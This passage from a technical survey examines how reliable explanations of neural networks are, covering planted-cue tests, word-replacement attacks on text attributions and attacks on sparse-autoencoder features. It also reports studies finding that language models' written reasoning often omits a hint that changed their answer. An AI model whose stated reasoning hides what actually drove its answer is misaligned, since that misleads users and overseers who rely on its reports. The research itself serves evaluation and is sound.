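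The experiments used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, with a small network and a ResNet-50. The researchers altered all the training images in one class. In the hand X-rays, for example, they added a hospital's initials to every image of a child before puberty. They trained other networks on images with a pattern of stripes or a slight background blur that people can easily miss.

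A network might ignore the planted cue, so the test has to confirm that it does not. If $c$ is the cue and $j$ the class it goes with, the spurious score is

$$\Pr\big( f(x + c) \text{ predicts } j \;\big|\; f(x) \text{ does not predict } j \big)$$

Suppose a network assigns 200 hand X-rays to older age groups. If adding the tag moves 180 of them to the youngest group, the score is 0.9. Adebayo and colleagues counted a network as relying on the cue if it scored above 0.85. For comparison, they trained normal networks, which scored below 0.1 for every cue and class.

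They define the right explanation for a network that relies on the tag as a map that highlights only the tag. The table gives the average SSIM between that ideal map and each method's maps, using only images that contain the tag. The columns headed "ignored" are for a normal network, so a good method should score low there.

| Method | Hand: tag used | Hand: tag ignored | Knee: tag used | Knee: tag ignored | Dogs: tag used | Dogs: tag ignored |
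|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

All four methods highlight the tag almost as much when the network ignores it as when the network uses it, so the "used" columns alone don't show that the methods work or that guided backpropagation is the best of them. For the dogs, the gradient map resembles the ideal map slightly more when the tag has no influence. A developer who saw a bright tag in one of these maps could not conclude much about whether the network used it. Guided backpropagation probably leads in both kinds of column because a printed tag has sharp edges.

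A planted-feature test therefore needs a control network that does not use the feature. Without one, the edge detector that Adebayo's earlier paper used for comparison might pass. The ideal map is also slightly too strict, because a network with a spurious score of 0.9 may still use the bones to some extent, and a map that correctly gave them some credit would lose points.

None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background, even though the researchers knew where it was. In a 2021 study that Adebayo and colleagues cite, Zhou and co-authors likewise found that attributions were ineffective for cues that people cannot easily see. Kim and co-authors used a synthetic benchmark the same year and found that attributions often credit irrelevant features even in simple settings.

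Adebayo and colleagues tested two other kinds of explanation. TCAV measures how much a prediction depends on a concept the user defines with example images. It detected the tag and the stripes when the user tested for them, but missed the blur. It raised fewer false alarms than the attributions. Influence functions, which rank training images, put more tagged images near the top when the network relied on the tag, but only if the image being explained also contained the tag.

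Results on artificial data may not carry over to real data, a warning Chaszczewicz attributes to a 2019 paper by Yang and Kim. A method that finds a small, sharp, unchanging tag in the corner of an X-ray may well miss skin colour or image texture, which are spread out, lack sharp edges and vary between images.

### When nobody knows what to look for

Two earlier studies were more encouraging. In 2020, Adebayo and other co-authors found that certain attributions could reveal a spurious cue, and Han and co-authors found the same for influence functions. But in both studies the tester knew the cue in advance, whereas the engineer in the arthritis example does not. She may look only at X-rays from her own hospital, which have no tag.

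To imitate her position, the 2022 study compared the maps of the two kinds of network on images without the cue. For the hand X-rays, the average SSIM was between 0.35 and 0.39 for three of the methods and 0.75 for guided backpropagation. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not alert anyone to the tag. The conclusion is sound, but these numbers are not the best evidence for it. By the paper's rule of thumb, a score below 0.4 means that two maps look only weakly alike, so most of the methods responded to the difference between the networks. The maps still could not show what the difference was, because even a perfect explanation of an image cannot highlight a tag that the image does not contain.

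TCAV had the same limitation. When the list of concepts did not include the tag, the ranking of the remaining concepts did not differ significantly between the two networks. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) rates some explanation methods more favourably, using a measure that applies to every type of explanation. It too compares networks that rely on a cue with networks that do not, which an engineer with only one network to check cannot do.

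Adebayo and colleagues also gave the explanations to 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. Participants rated how likely they would be to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Some had received a warning about possible spurious cues. The table shows the median ratings.

| Explanation | Normal network, no warning | Normal network, warning | Spurious network, no warning | Spurious network, warning |
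|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only participants who had both a warning and TCAV tended to reject the spurious network. Without a warning, the median rating never fell below the neutral 3. The explanations had some effect, since people who saw none gave the same network a 4. But influence functions lowered the normal network's rating just as much, so the lower rating they produced did not reflect any ability to tell the two networks apart.

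For a visible cue, the paper advises developers to explain images that contain the suspected cue, and to request the explanation for the class associated with that cue. A developer who knows both the cue and the class can often test the network without an explanation, for example by pasting the tag onto a few hundred X-rays and counting how many predictions change. Adebayo and colleagues used this method to establish which networks relied on the tag. The test is harder to run for the scanner in the hip-fracture case, because a developer can't change which scanner took an existing X-ray.

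## Explanations of text classifiers and language models

Someone testing an image explanation can change every pixel by an amount too small to see, but can't change words this way. A text model turns each word into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the word. A program could change those numbers slightly, but the result usually wouldn't be the embedding of any real word, so nobody could type it. Testers therefore delete or replace words instead. Readers can see these changes, so the tester has to show that the text still means the same thing. If it doesn't, a different explanation may be correct.

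### Removing words

A simple attribution method for text, called leave-one-out, deletes word $i$ and records how far the probability $f$ of the predicted label falls:

$$\phi_i = f(x) - f(x_{-i})$$

*Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (Feng, Wallace and colleagues, 2018) tests word-importance scores with input reduction, which repeatedly deletes the least important word and recomputes the scores for as long as the prediction stays the same. If the scores are right, the remaining words should be the ones the model needs. To save time, the program approximates each score by multiplying the gradient by the word's embedding. It also considers deleting any of the five least important words at each step, to find the shortest possible text.

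The experiments used three tasks. In SQuAD, the model answers a question by picking out a phrase from a paragraph. In SNLI, it classifies a second sentence as following from the first, contradicting it, or doing neither. In VQA, it answers a question about a picture. The program shortened the question in SQuAD and VQA and the second sentence in SNLI, and left the rest of the input unchanged.

The program reduced the SQuAD question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" to "did". The model still gave the correct answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. In SNLI, the program reduced "Two man is dancing on the street" to "dancing", and the model gave the same label. The reduced inputs averaged about two words in each task.

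Feng and colleagues then gave people 200 examples per task. The model had answered all of them correctly, and by design it gave the same answers to the reduced versions.

| Task | People's accuracy, full text | People's accuracy, reduced text |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (F1 score) | 81 | 32 |
| SNLI, sentence follows | 76% | 28% |
| SNLI, neither | 55% | 53% |
| SNLI, contradiction | 76% | 61% |
| VQA | 76% | 41% |

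The "neither" row hardly changes, probably because "neither" is a natural answer when a sentence contains too little information. When people had to choose between a reduced text and one with the same number of words deleted at random, they split almost evenly on SQuAD and SNLI, and preferred the reduced text 62% of the time on VQA.

These results reveal more about the models than about the scores. Another SQuAD question asked where the Broncos practised for the Super Bowl, and the paragraph named the practice grounds of two teams. The program deleted "Broncos" first, and the model's confidence stayed at about 0.9. Feng and colleagues point out that the low score for "Broncos" was correct, because the model didn't rely on the team's name. A person who saw the heat map would correctly learn that the model had this worrying flaw.

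The later steps are harder to interpret. A one-word question is off-manifold, so the model's confidence on it may have little to do with how it handled the full question. The model also still has the whole paragraph, so it may simply pick the phrase that most resembles an answer.

The importance scores changed a lot as the program deleted words. For a question about which company won a free advertisement in a contest, "advertisement" went from the most important word at one step to the least important at the next, although the program had deleted only the lowest-scoring word in between. Feng and colleagues see this as the same instability that Ghorbani and colleagues found in images, except that it appeared without any search for a harmful change.

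Such a shift can also happen with correct scores. Suppose a classifier gives "negative" a probability of 0.95 if a review contains "awful" or "dull", and 0.5 otherwise. For a review with both words, deleting either one alone leaves the probability at 0.95, so both score 0. If "dull" is removed first, "awful" scores 0.45. Both sets of scores are correct, but the first would mislead anyone who took it to mean that neither word mattered. This form of the saturation problem is common in text because writers repeat themselves.

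As a remedy, Feng and colleagues trained the models further to make less confident predictions on reduced texts, by adding a reward for spreading probability evenly over the labels. The average length of reduced SQuAD questions rose from 2.3 to 5.0 words, and accuracy on normal questions stayed about the same. For SNLI, the average rose less, from 1.5 to 2.2 words.

### Replacing words

Replacing words keeps the text closer to normal language. Sinha, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Perturbing Inputs for Fragile Interpretations in Deep Natural Language Processing*, adapted TextFooler, an earlier program that swaps words to change a classifier's prediction. Their version keeps the prediction and changes the attribution:

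1. It ranks the words by leave-one-out score and starts with the most important.
2. It looks up the word's 50 nearest neighbours in a set of embeddings designed to place synonyms close together.
3. It rejects a replacement if it is a different part of speech, if the new sentence's overall embedding is too far from the old one's, or if the predicted label changes.
4. From the rest, it keeps the replacement that changes the attribution most, then moves on to the next word, until it has replaced half the words.

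In one example, the film review "a sometimes tedious film" became "a occasionally exasperating flick". The classifier still classified it as negative, but its confidence fell from 0.98 to 0.57.

The table shows results for integrated gradients on 500 sentences from SST-2, a collection of film reviews. The numbers are rank correlations between the original and new attributions, with negative values counted as 0. "Random" means the program chose randomly among the permitted replacements. DistilBERT, RoBERTa and BERT are language models that process a whole text and can be trained to classify it. The BERT model here had extra training to resist TextFooler.

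| Share of words replaced | DistilBERT: attack | DistilBERT: random | RoBERTa: attack | RoBERTa: random | BERT: attack | BERT: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10% | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.53 | 0.73 |
| 10–20% | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| 20–30% | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| 40–50% | 0.31 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.14 | 0.36 |

The attack always changed the attributions more than random word replacement did, but random replacement accounts for much of the change. With fewer than 10% of the words replaced, the correlation between DistilBERT's original and new attributions was 0.65 under attack and 0.80 under random replacement. BERT's extra training protected its predictions, but its attributions were the least stable of the three models.

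*Fooling Explanations in Text Classifiers* (Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues, 2022) reports a larger test of attacks on gradients, integrated gradients and attention weights, using five datasets of news and reviews, with up to six kinds of network for each. The attack blanks out each word in turn to find the ones that affect the attribution most, then tries 15 synonyms for each of those. It needs only the model's outputs and attributions, and it beat random replacement in every combination tested. Choosing the right synonym mattered more than choosing the right word to replace. The altered texts also worked on other networks and explanation methods, but much less well than on the ones they were made for.

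They also compiled lists of the replacements that worked most often, such as "decent" for "good" and "tar" for "oil". Applying such a list to new texts lowered the correlation and required no access to the model, so an attacker who knows only the subject of the texts could do it.

### Whether the meaning survived

Some of these replacements clearly changed the meaning. In one headline, the program replaced the name of Rumsfeld, then US defence secretary, with "clinton". The correlation between the attributions for the two versions fell to −0.07, but the new headline was about a different person, so the attributions should have changed somewhat.

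Most of these studies check whether altered text keeps its meaning with software that compares sentence embeddings and returns a similarity of up to 1. In the 2022 test, similarity mostly stayed above 0.7, but that threshold is too low to be reassuring. A later paper by the same group, *Estimating the Adversarial Robustness of Attributions in Text with Transformers* (Ivankay, Rigotti and colleagues, 2022), shows the earlier program changing "press the delete key" to "newspaper the delete key", which still scores 0.8. In *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019), which introduced TextFooler, people checked that altered texts were readable and similar in meaning, a slower but much more convincing method.

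In their later paper, Ivankay and co-authors score an attack by dividing the change in the attribution by the change in the text, much as Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola measured instability, and they require the predicted label to stay the same. Their new program takes replacement words from a masked language model, which predicts a missing word from the words around it. In one example, the program changed "press the delete key" to "hit the delete key". The correlation between the original and new attributions fell to −0.05, and the attack scored 30, compared with 1.1 for "newspaper".

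However, a masked language model picks words that fit the sentence, and they may change its meaning. In a headline about American football, it replaced "week" with "playoffs" and "streak" with "steelers". The new headline reads well and has a similarity of 0.97 to the original, but the facts are different. A high score can therefore mean that the attribution is unstable or that the similarity software failed to detect a change of meaning.

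Even when replacing a word with a perfect synonym changes the attribution, the new attribution may be faithful to the model. Suppose a classifier adds up one weight per word, with 0 for "film" and −2 for "flick". Replacing "film" with "flick" changes that word's attribution from 0 to −2, and both values are correct. The fault is in the model, which treats the two synonyms differently. An attacker can therefore change the attribution of this linear text classifier by replacing one word, but cannot change the gradient of a linear image classifier.

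### Separating the attack from the noise in LIME

For text, LIME makes its altered copies by deleting random words, so its scores again vary between runs. In *Are Your Explanations Reliable?* (2023), Burger, Chen and Le argue that Sinha and co-authors exaggerated LIME's sensitivity to word changes by using only 500 copies per explanation. Burger and co-authors also object to replacing the most important words, since that changes the explanation almost by definition.

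The XAIFooler attack leaves the explanation's highest-scored words alone and replaces up to a tenth of the others, or up to three words if a tenth is fewer than three. In one example, a patient describes a skin rash and joint pain, and the classifier predicts peptic ulcers. Changing "gets" to "becomes" and "regularly" to "consistently" moves "joint" from third to eleventh in the explanation's ranking but doesn't change the prediction.

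The table shows the share of top-ranked words that stayed at the top for a BERT classifier. It counts the top five words for film reviews, three for symptoms and two for the very short texts in the gender dataset.

| Dataset | LIME run again on the same text | Random replacement | XAIFooler |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 83% | 80% | 72% |
| Symptoms and diagnoses | 85% | 80% | 74% |
| Gender bias | 87% | 75% | 71% |

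For film reviews, the attack displaced 28% of the top words, but rerunning LIME on the unchanged text displaced 17%. The attack therefore has an effect, but a much smaller one than the 28% suggests. The gender texts average 11 words, so replacing three words changes more than a quarter of a typical text.

An attack's success rate also depends on how one measures the difference between explanations. *Towards Robust and Accurate Stability Estimation of Local Surrogate Models* (2025) reports that attacks on LIME almost always succeed when success means a drop in Kendall's rank correlation, mainly because that measure picks up LIME's own random variation. Under measures that concentrate on the top few words, few attacks succeed unless the threshold is lenient.

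### Attributions for large language models

Research on larger models uses many of the same tests. *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems* (2026) compares BERT and RoBERTa with two sizes each of Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1, which generate text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It measures how often the most influential token changes when the text changes slightly, and reports the rate separately for cases where the predicted label stayed the same. The generative models had more stable explanations, especially on long film reviews. Their size may partly explain this, since the smallest Llama 3.1 has 8 billion weights and BERT-base has about 110 million.

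Stability can conflict with other goals. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) deals with prompts that contain the same information twice, where an attribution may credit both copies. Its method, RISE, is designed to give less credit to redundant text. RISE handles repetition better than the methods it was compared with, but its rankings are less stable. After a paraphrase, the rank correlation was 0.69, although 86% of the top five items stayed the same.

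*Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) reports that its attributions vary less than those of other methods when random noise is added to the embeddings. This is weak evidence of robustness, because no prompt corresponds to the noisy embeddings and random noise is a much milder test than a deliberate search.

*Beyond Unsafe Detection* (2026) has a stronger design because it compares attributions with labelled evidence. The task is to find which user messages in a conversation led a model to give an unsafe reply. After each user message was paraphrased, the F1 score for finding the right messages fell from 61.9 to 46.9, while the score for finding the right words within messages fell only from 91.4 to 88.0. In conversations with no labelled evidence, the rate of false attributions was about 27% both before and after paraphrasing, so measuring only the change would not have revealed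 that the rate was high.

Attributions also vary between copies of a model. In *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), researchers trained a model on SST-2 five times with different random seeds. For 14.5% of pairs of neighbouring tokens, the order in which attention ranked the two tokens was unstable. The paper calls this result preliminary, and attention weights are only one kind of attribution.

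### Features inside a language model

A sparse autoencoder explains what is going on inside a language model instead of scoring the words of the prompt. It takes the model's activations at one layer, a vector $h$, and computes

$$z = \phi(W h + b)$$

where $\phi$ sets most entries to zero. Each entry of $z$ is a feature. People look at the texts that activate a feature most and give it a label, such as "sports" or "verbs of sudden movement". The active features then serve as a list of the concepts the model is using.

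Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, tested how much the list of most active features changes when one token of the prompt changes. They measured the overlap between two texts' lists by top-k intersection, counting shared features instead of shared high-scoring pixels. In untargeted attacks, they tried to minimise the overlap with the original text, and in targeted attacks, they tried to maximise the overlap with a chosen, unrelated text. They also tried to switch single features on or off.

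The search resembles the gradient search on images, but it has to end at a real token. The overlap gives no gradient, so the program follows the gradient of the similarity between the values of $Wh + b$ for the two texts. It uses this gradient to pick 300 promising tokens for a position, then measures the actual overlap for a random selection of them and keeps the best. It repeats this for 10 rounds in untargeted attacks and 30 in targeted ones. It attacks every position in the text separately, and also tries adding one token at the end. The published results average over all these attempts, including those at unpromising positions.

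The models were Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B, with autoencoders of 16,000 to 131,000 features. Each text was followed by the words "The previous sentence is about", and the features came from the last position, where the model predicts the topic. The table shows successful attacks on news headlines from AG News and film reviews from SST-2. The last column gives the overlap with the original text for untargeted attacks and with the target text for targeted ones.

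| Attack | Original text | Change | Overlap before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | "Office Depot Sees Profit Below Views" | "Depot" to "UITableView" | 100% to 24% |
| Untargeted | "blanchett 's performance confirms her power once again" | "again" to "adaptiveStyles" | 100% to 18% |
| Targeted, at a headline about a runner | "Federated sales decline in August" | "sales" to "defenses" | 27% to 61% |
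| Targeted, at a negative review | "a subtle and well-crafted (for the most part) chiller" | "(" to "atividade" | 29% to 67% |

On Gemma 2 9B, untargeted attacks left an average feature overlap of about 20% to 30% with the original text, and targeted attacks nearly doubled the overlap with the unrelated target text. Attacks on single features switched off about 90% of the features selected. Switching on a feature that was active in the target text worked more than 60% of the time. For example, replacing "bounce" with "estate" in "Google shares bounce up 18 in trading debut" moved one feature from rank 9,715 to rank 9. Attempts to switch on the least active features consistently failed, probably because many of them never activate for any text.

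Attacks also worked at other layers, and texts altered to fool one model still had some effect on another.

### How far the activations moved

If the attack had changed the model's own activations just as much, the autoencoder would only be reflecting that change. To check this, Li and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts one concept from the activations. The probe detected whether a headline was about business in AG News and whether a review was positive in SST-2. They counted how many more texts the probe missed after the attack.

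| Dataset | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | +1.8 points | +0.4 points | 0.0 points |
| SST-2 | +4.5 points | +1.5 points | +2.3 points |

The probes for the other two datasets missed at most 2.3 points more. The models' summaries of the altered texts also rarely reflected the new token. Li and colleagues conclude that the attacks did not substantially change the models' internal representations.

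The evidence supports only the narrower conclusion that the probe could still read one broad concept from the activations. Suppose the activations are $(h_1, h_2)$, the probe reads only $h_1$, and a feature is active when $h_2$ is positive. Moving from $(5, 0.1)$ to $(5, -0.1)$ or from $(5, 4)$ to $(5, -4)$ switches the feature off. Neither move changes the probe's output, but only the first is small. Comparing the distance between the two activation vectors with the distance between those of unrelated texts would help to distinguish these cases.

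### Whether one token is a small change

The test also assumes that changing one token changes the meaning only slightly. Li and colleagues state this as a condition on a hypothetical true list of concepts $f_c(x)$ for each text:

$$L_1 \, d_x(x, x') \le d_c\big(f_c(x), f_c(x')\big) \le L_2 \, d_x(x, x')$$

Here $d_x$ counts the tokens that differ, $d_c$ is the distance in meaning, and $L_1$ and $L_2$ are positive constants. The condition does not guarantee that changing one token changes the meaning only slightly. Two different texts always differ by at least one token, so if no two texts can be more than 10 apart in meaning, $L_2 = 10$ satisfies the upper limit for every pair, including two headlines that differ only in saying "profit" or "loss".

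In practice, changing a single word often changes what a text is about. Replacing "sales" with "defenses" in the five-word text "Federated sales decline in August" removes the only word that clearly marks it as business news, so a faithful list of concepts should change. Similarly, "UITableView" is a term from iPhone programming, so features for computer code should probably become active when it appears.

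For comparison, Li and colleagues had another language model replace one word with a synonym, 50 times per text. The most active features overlapped with those of the original text by 66% to 73% on average, and none of the selected single features switched on or off. So ordinary rewording changes roughly 30% of the most active features, which is a lot for features that are supposed to represent concepts. But the much larger changes came from tokens that usually made the text ungrammatical or nonsensical.

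The best evidence that a feature's label can fail comes from a feature in Gemma 2 9B that activates on words such as "hurled", "fled" and "fell". In a sentence about a stabbed man who hurled a radio at a post, replacing the earlier word "several" with "Mesozoic" switched the feature off at "hurled". The man still hurls the radio, so a reader who relied on the label would wrongly conclude that the sentence contains no such action. Li and colleagues show only a handful of these cases, and a larger collection would be more informative than the average overlap.

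### Written reasons and planted cues

A language model can also explain an answer in words, often by writing out its reasoning first. Leave-one-out scores for every word would not show whether these reasons are faithful, but a planted cue can. The tester asks a question, then asks it again with a cue that points to a particular answer, such as a note that a professor favours option B. If the answer switches to B, the cue very probably caused the switch, and the tester checks whether the written reasons mention it:

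$$\text{mention rate} = \Pr(\text{reasons mention the cue} \mid \text{answer switches to the cued option})$$

Turpin, Michael and colleagues introduced this kind of test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). One of their cues was a set of worked examples in which the correct answer was always option A. The cues lowered the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 by as much as 36% on a set of reasoning tasks. The models' written reasons hardly ever mentioned the cues and were instead plausible arguments for the wrong answer.

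Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues repeated the test on models trained to reason at length, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). When the models had used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39%.

The result depends heavily on which text counts as the explanation. Reasoning models write a long reasoning trace before the answer, and users may see only the answer. *Lie to Me* (2026) measured both. These are the three models with the most extreme differences:

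| Model | Reasoning trace mentions the hint | Answer mentions the hint |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 97.8% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.8% | 5.3% |

A reader would nearly always see the hint in these models' traces but would almost never learn of it from the answer alone. Rates varied widely between model families and were lower for hints that applied social pressure, such as a user's stated opinion, than for hints that involved breaking a rule.

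The measured rates also depend on the judge. One automated judge, a Claude Sonnet model, rated 69.7% of the explanations faithful. Another, which combined a keyword search with a smaller model, rated 82.6% faithful. The two differed by 43 percentage points for hints that gave the user's opinion, possibly because an explanation can repeat that opinion without saying that it affected the answer. With differences this large, rates from two studies are comparable only if both used the same judge.

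Random variation is another source of error, because a language model can give different answers to the same prompt. Suppose 60 of 200 answers switch to the cued option, but 15 also switch to it when the tester repeats the question without a cue. Up to a quarter of the 60 switches may then be unrelated to the cue, and the model's explanations for those switches would correctly omit it.

### Omitting a cause and denying it

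A more basic objection is that every explanation leaves something out, and omitting a cause doesn't amount to denying it. If a model gives a sound argument for answering B, that argument may have contributed to the answer even if the professor's opinion was decisive. An attribution has to give the opinion a score, so a score of 0 amounts to a claim that the opinion didn't matter. A written explanation makes that claim only if it says that the answer rests on the argument alone.

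The objection is a good reason not to call every omission a lie, but it is a much weaker defense of the explanation as a guide to what the answer depended on. If the cue changed the answer, a reader who doesn't know this will wrongly expect the same answer without the cue. Studies would be more informative if they separately counted how often the cue is given as a reason, left out, or described as having no influence.

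A high mention rate covers only the cues that the tester thought of, which are usually short and easy to name. Explanations that mention the influence of a professor's opinion might still omit the model's bias toward longer answers.

Mentioning the right cause also doesn't show that the model needed the rest of its reasoning. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tests this by checking whether the answer changes when part of the reasoning is removed. For three models, including Claude Opus and DeepSeek-V3.2, this measure of necessity was only 28% to 35% on reviews with conflicting cues, such as "terrible acting but beautiful story", and that was at or near each model's highest score. A fourth model, MiniMax-M2.5, scored at least 66% on every task and 100% on reviews with a single cue.

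Written reasons can be true even when the score is low. If a review contains the words "awful" and "dull", a model may correctly give both as reasons and still call the review negative when either one is removed.

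## Measuring and reporting the results

A stability test compares the explanations of two similar inputs, so its result depends on which inputs count as similar and which explanations count as different. Researchers have defined both in several ways, and the same model and explanation method can pass under one definition and fail under another.

### Which inputs count as similar

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, define the max-sensitivity of an attribution $\phi$ at the input $x$ as

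$$\max_{\|x' - x\| \le r} \|\phi(x') - \phi(x)\|$$

Max-sensitivity counts every input within distance $r$ as similar, even one that the model labels differently. An earlier measure by Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola divides the change in the attribution by the change in the input. That ratio can be infinite for a ReLU network because its gradient jumps, whereas max-sensitivity stays finite as long as the attribution scores do.

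*Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations* (Bhatt, Weller and Moura, 2020) uses the same formula but counts only real records from the dataset that lie within $r$ and get the same output. It also defines an average sensitivity, which replaces the maximum with a mean.

These definitions can give very different values. In the earlier example of $\max(x_1, x_2)$ at $(1.01, 1.00)$, with the gradient as the explanation and $r = 0.02$, the max-sensitivity is $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. The point $(1.00, 1.01)$ lies within the radius, and the gradient there is $(0, 1)$ instead of $(1, 0)$. The gradient switches at only 28% of the points within the radius, so the average change is 0.40. If the dataset has no other record that close, the version that uses real records gives 0.

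Photographs almost never lie within a small distance of one another, so a tester who uses real images has to choose a large radius, and the correct explanations for images that far apart may differ. Real records work better for large tables with many near-duplicates, where they also avoid off-manifold inputs.

### When two explanations count as different

Suppose a saliency map over a row of 100 pixels scores pixels 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 as 1 and the rest as 0. After a tiny change in the input, the highlighted pixels are 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10. A viewer sees the same striped patch at the same end of the row, but the two maps share none of their five highest-scoring pixels, so the top-5 intersection is 0. The cosine similarity, which is the cosine of the angle between the two maps treated as vectors, is also 0, and Spearman's rank correlation is −0.05. All three measures would have given these same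 values if the stripes had moved to the far end of the row.

Rank correlation over all features can also stay high when the most important features change. If the 100 highest-ranked of 10,000 features swap places with the next 100, the top-100 intersection is 0 but Spearman's correlation is above 0.9999. *Enhanced Regularizers for Attributional Robustness* (2020) reports a median Spearman correlation of 0.91 on traffic signs for networks trained without any defence, and 0.74 on photographs of flowers. Even with a correlation of 0.91, the set of top pixels can be completely different.

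SSIM (structural similarity), the measure from the randomisation tests, combines two comparisons in each patch of the maps $A$ and $B$, one of average brightness $\mu$ and one of the pattern of light and dark:

$$\text{SSIM} = \frac{(2\mu_A\mu_B + C_1)(2\sigma_{AB} + C_2)}{(\mu_A^2 + \mu_B^2 + C_1)(\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C_2)}$$

The covariance $\sigma_{AB}$ is high when bright pixels in one map coincide with bright pixels in the other. In the example, the row can be divided into ten patches of ten pixels. In the first patch, every bright pixel in one map falls on a dark pixel in the other, so SSIM is about −1, the lowest possible value. The other nine patches are blank in both maps and score 1, so the average is 0.8. Cropping the row to its first ten pixels would lower the result from 0.8 to about −1. SSIM is useful for checking whether local patterns line up, but it gives high scores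 to maps with large blank areas and low scores when fine patterns move by a pixel.

A paper may need to give the formula even for a measure with a standard name. *Certified $\ell_2$ Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions* (2024) describes Kendall's correlation as the share of feature pairs in the same order in both maps, whereas the usual version also subtracts pairs in the opposite order. The paper's printed formula counts a pair only if the first feature has the higher score in both maps. Two identical maps would then get 0 if their scores rise from left to right and 1 if they fall. This may be only a misprint, but a reader can't be sure without the code.

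The choice of distance also affects comparisons between defences. *A Practical Upper Bound for the Worst-Case Attribution Deviations* (2023) lists training methods that reduce the sum of absolute differences, the Euclidean distance, or the angle between attributions. A test that uses one of these distances favours the defence trained to reduce it.

### Allowing for small shifts

Kamath, Mittal and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions*, argue that much of the reported fragility comes from measures that ignore where pixels are. Let $S$ and $T$ be the sets of $k$ highest-scored pixels before and after the change, and let $N_w(S)$ contain every pixel within $w$ rows and $w$ columns of a pixel in $S$. They replace top-k intersection with

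$$\text{precision} = \frac{|S \cap N_w(T)|}{k}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|N_w(S) \cap T|}{k}$$

In the striped example, both are 1 when $w = 1$. Before computing rank correlations, they replace each pixel's score with the average over its neighbourhood. With $w = 1$, this raises Spearman's correlation in the example from −0.05 to 0.95.

One test applied the top-k attack by Ghorbani and colleagues to integrated gradients, using images of handwritten digits and small pictures of clothes. Only about 40% of the top pixels stayed in the top set, but more than 90% were within one pixel of the new top set, so the attack had mostly moved the highlighted pixels a very short distance.

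Kamath and colleagues also change how they choose the top pixels. Their program picks the highest-scored pixel, rules out its neighbours, and repeats this with the remaining pixels until it has $k$ of them. This spreads the chosen pixels over more of the image. The table shows results for random noise on ImageNet with a ResNet-50, and its third column of numbers gives the results with both changes.

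| Explanation and training | Top-k intersection | Recall within 3 pixels | Same, with spread-out pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, ordinary training | 0.38 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Gradient, adversarial training | 0.17 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Integrated gradients, ordinary training | 0.26 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Integrated gradients, adversarial training | 0.19 | 0.73 | 0.86 |
| LRP, ordinary training | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
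| LRP, adversarial training | 0.24 | 0.41 | 0.82 |

Adversarial training makes integrated gradients less stable according to the first column and slightly more stable according to the other two. On smaller datasets, it improved stability under both the old and new measures.

The higher numbers are partly due to the measure. A window extending 3 pixels in each direction from a central pixel contains 49 pixels, so 1,000 such windows could cover nearly all of the 50,176 pixels in a standard ImageNet input. If two unrelated maps each had 1,000 top pixels scattered at random, their top-k intersection would average 2%, but their recall within 3 pixels would be about 60%. Spreading the pixels out raises this chance level. Without the chance level for comparable maps, it is hard to say how much stability a score of 0.75 or 0.86 represents.

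Kamath and colleagues also showed people a flower photograph with its original map and the map after noise or an attack. They report that 70% of responses agreed with the tolerant measure and 30% with top-k intersection. But they counted a response as agreement with the tolerant measure if the person found the maps the same, found them different but both related to the image, or preferred the altered map. The 70% could therefore include people who saw a clear difference but were counted as agreeing that it didn't matter.

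The criticism of top-k intersection is still sound. A tester should use a measure that distinguishes a shift of one pixel from a shift across the image. In the truck photograph, the heat map moved from the truck to a cloud, and a measure that tolerates shifts of a few pixels would still detect that change.

### Infidelity and other measures of faithfulness

No measure of stability can reveal an explanation that is steadily wrong, such as the constant one for the loan model in the first section. Yeh and colleagues pair max-sensitivity with a measure called infidelity:

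$$\mathbb{E}_I \Big[ \big( I^\top \phi(x) - ( f(x) - f(x - I) ) \big)^2 \Big]$$

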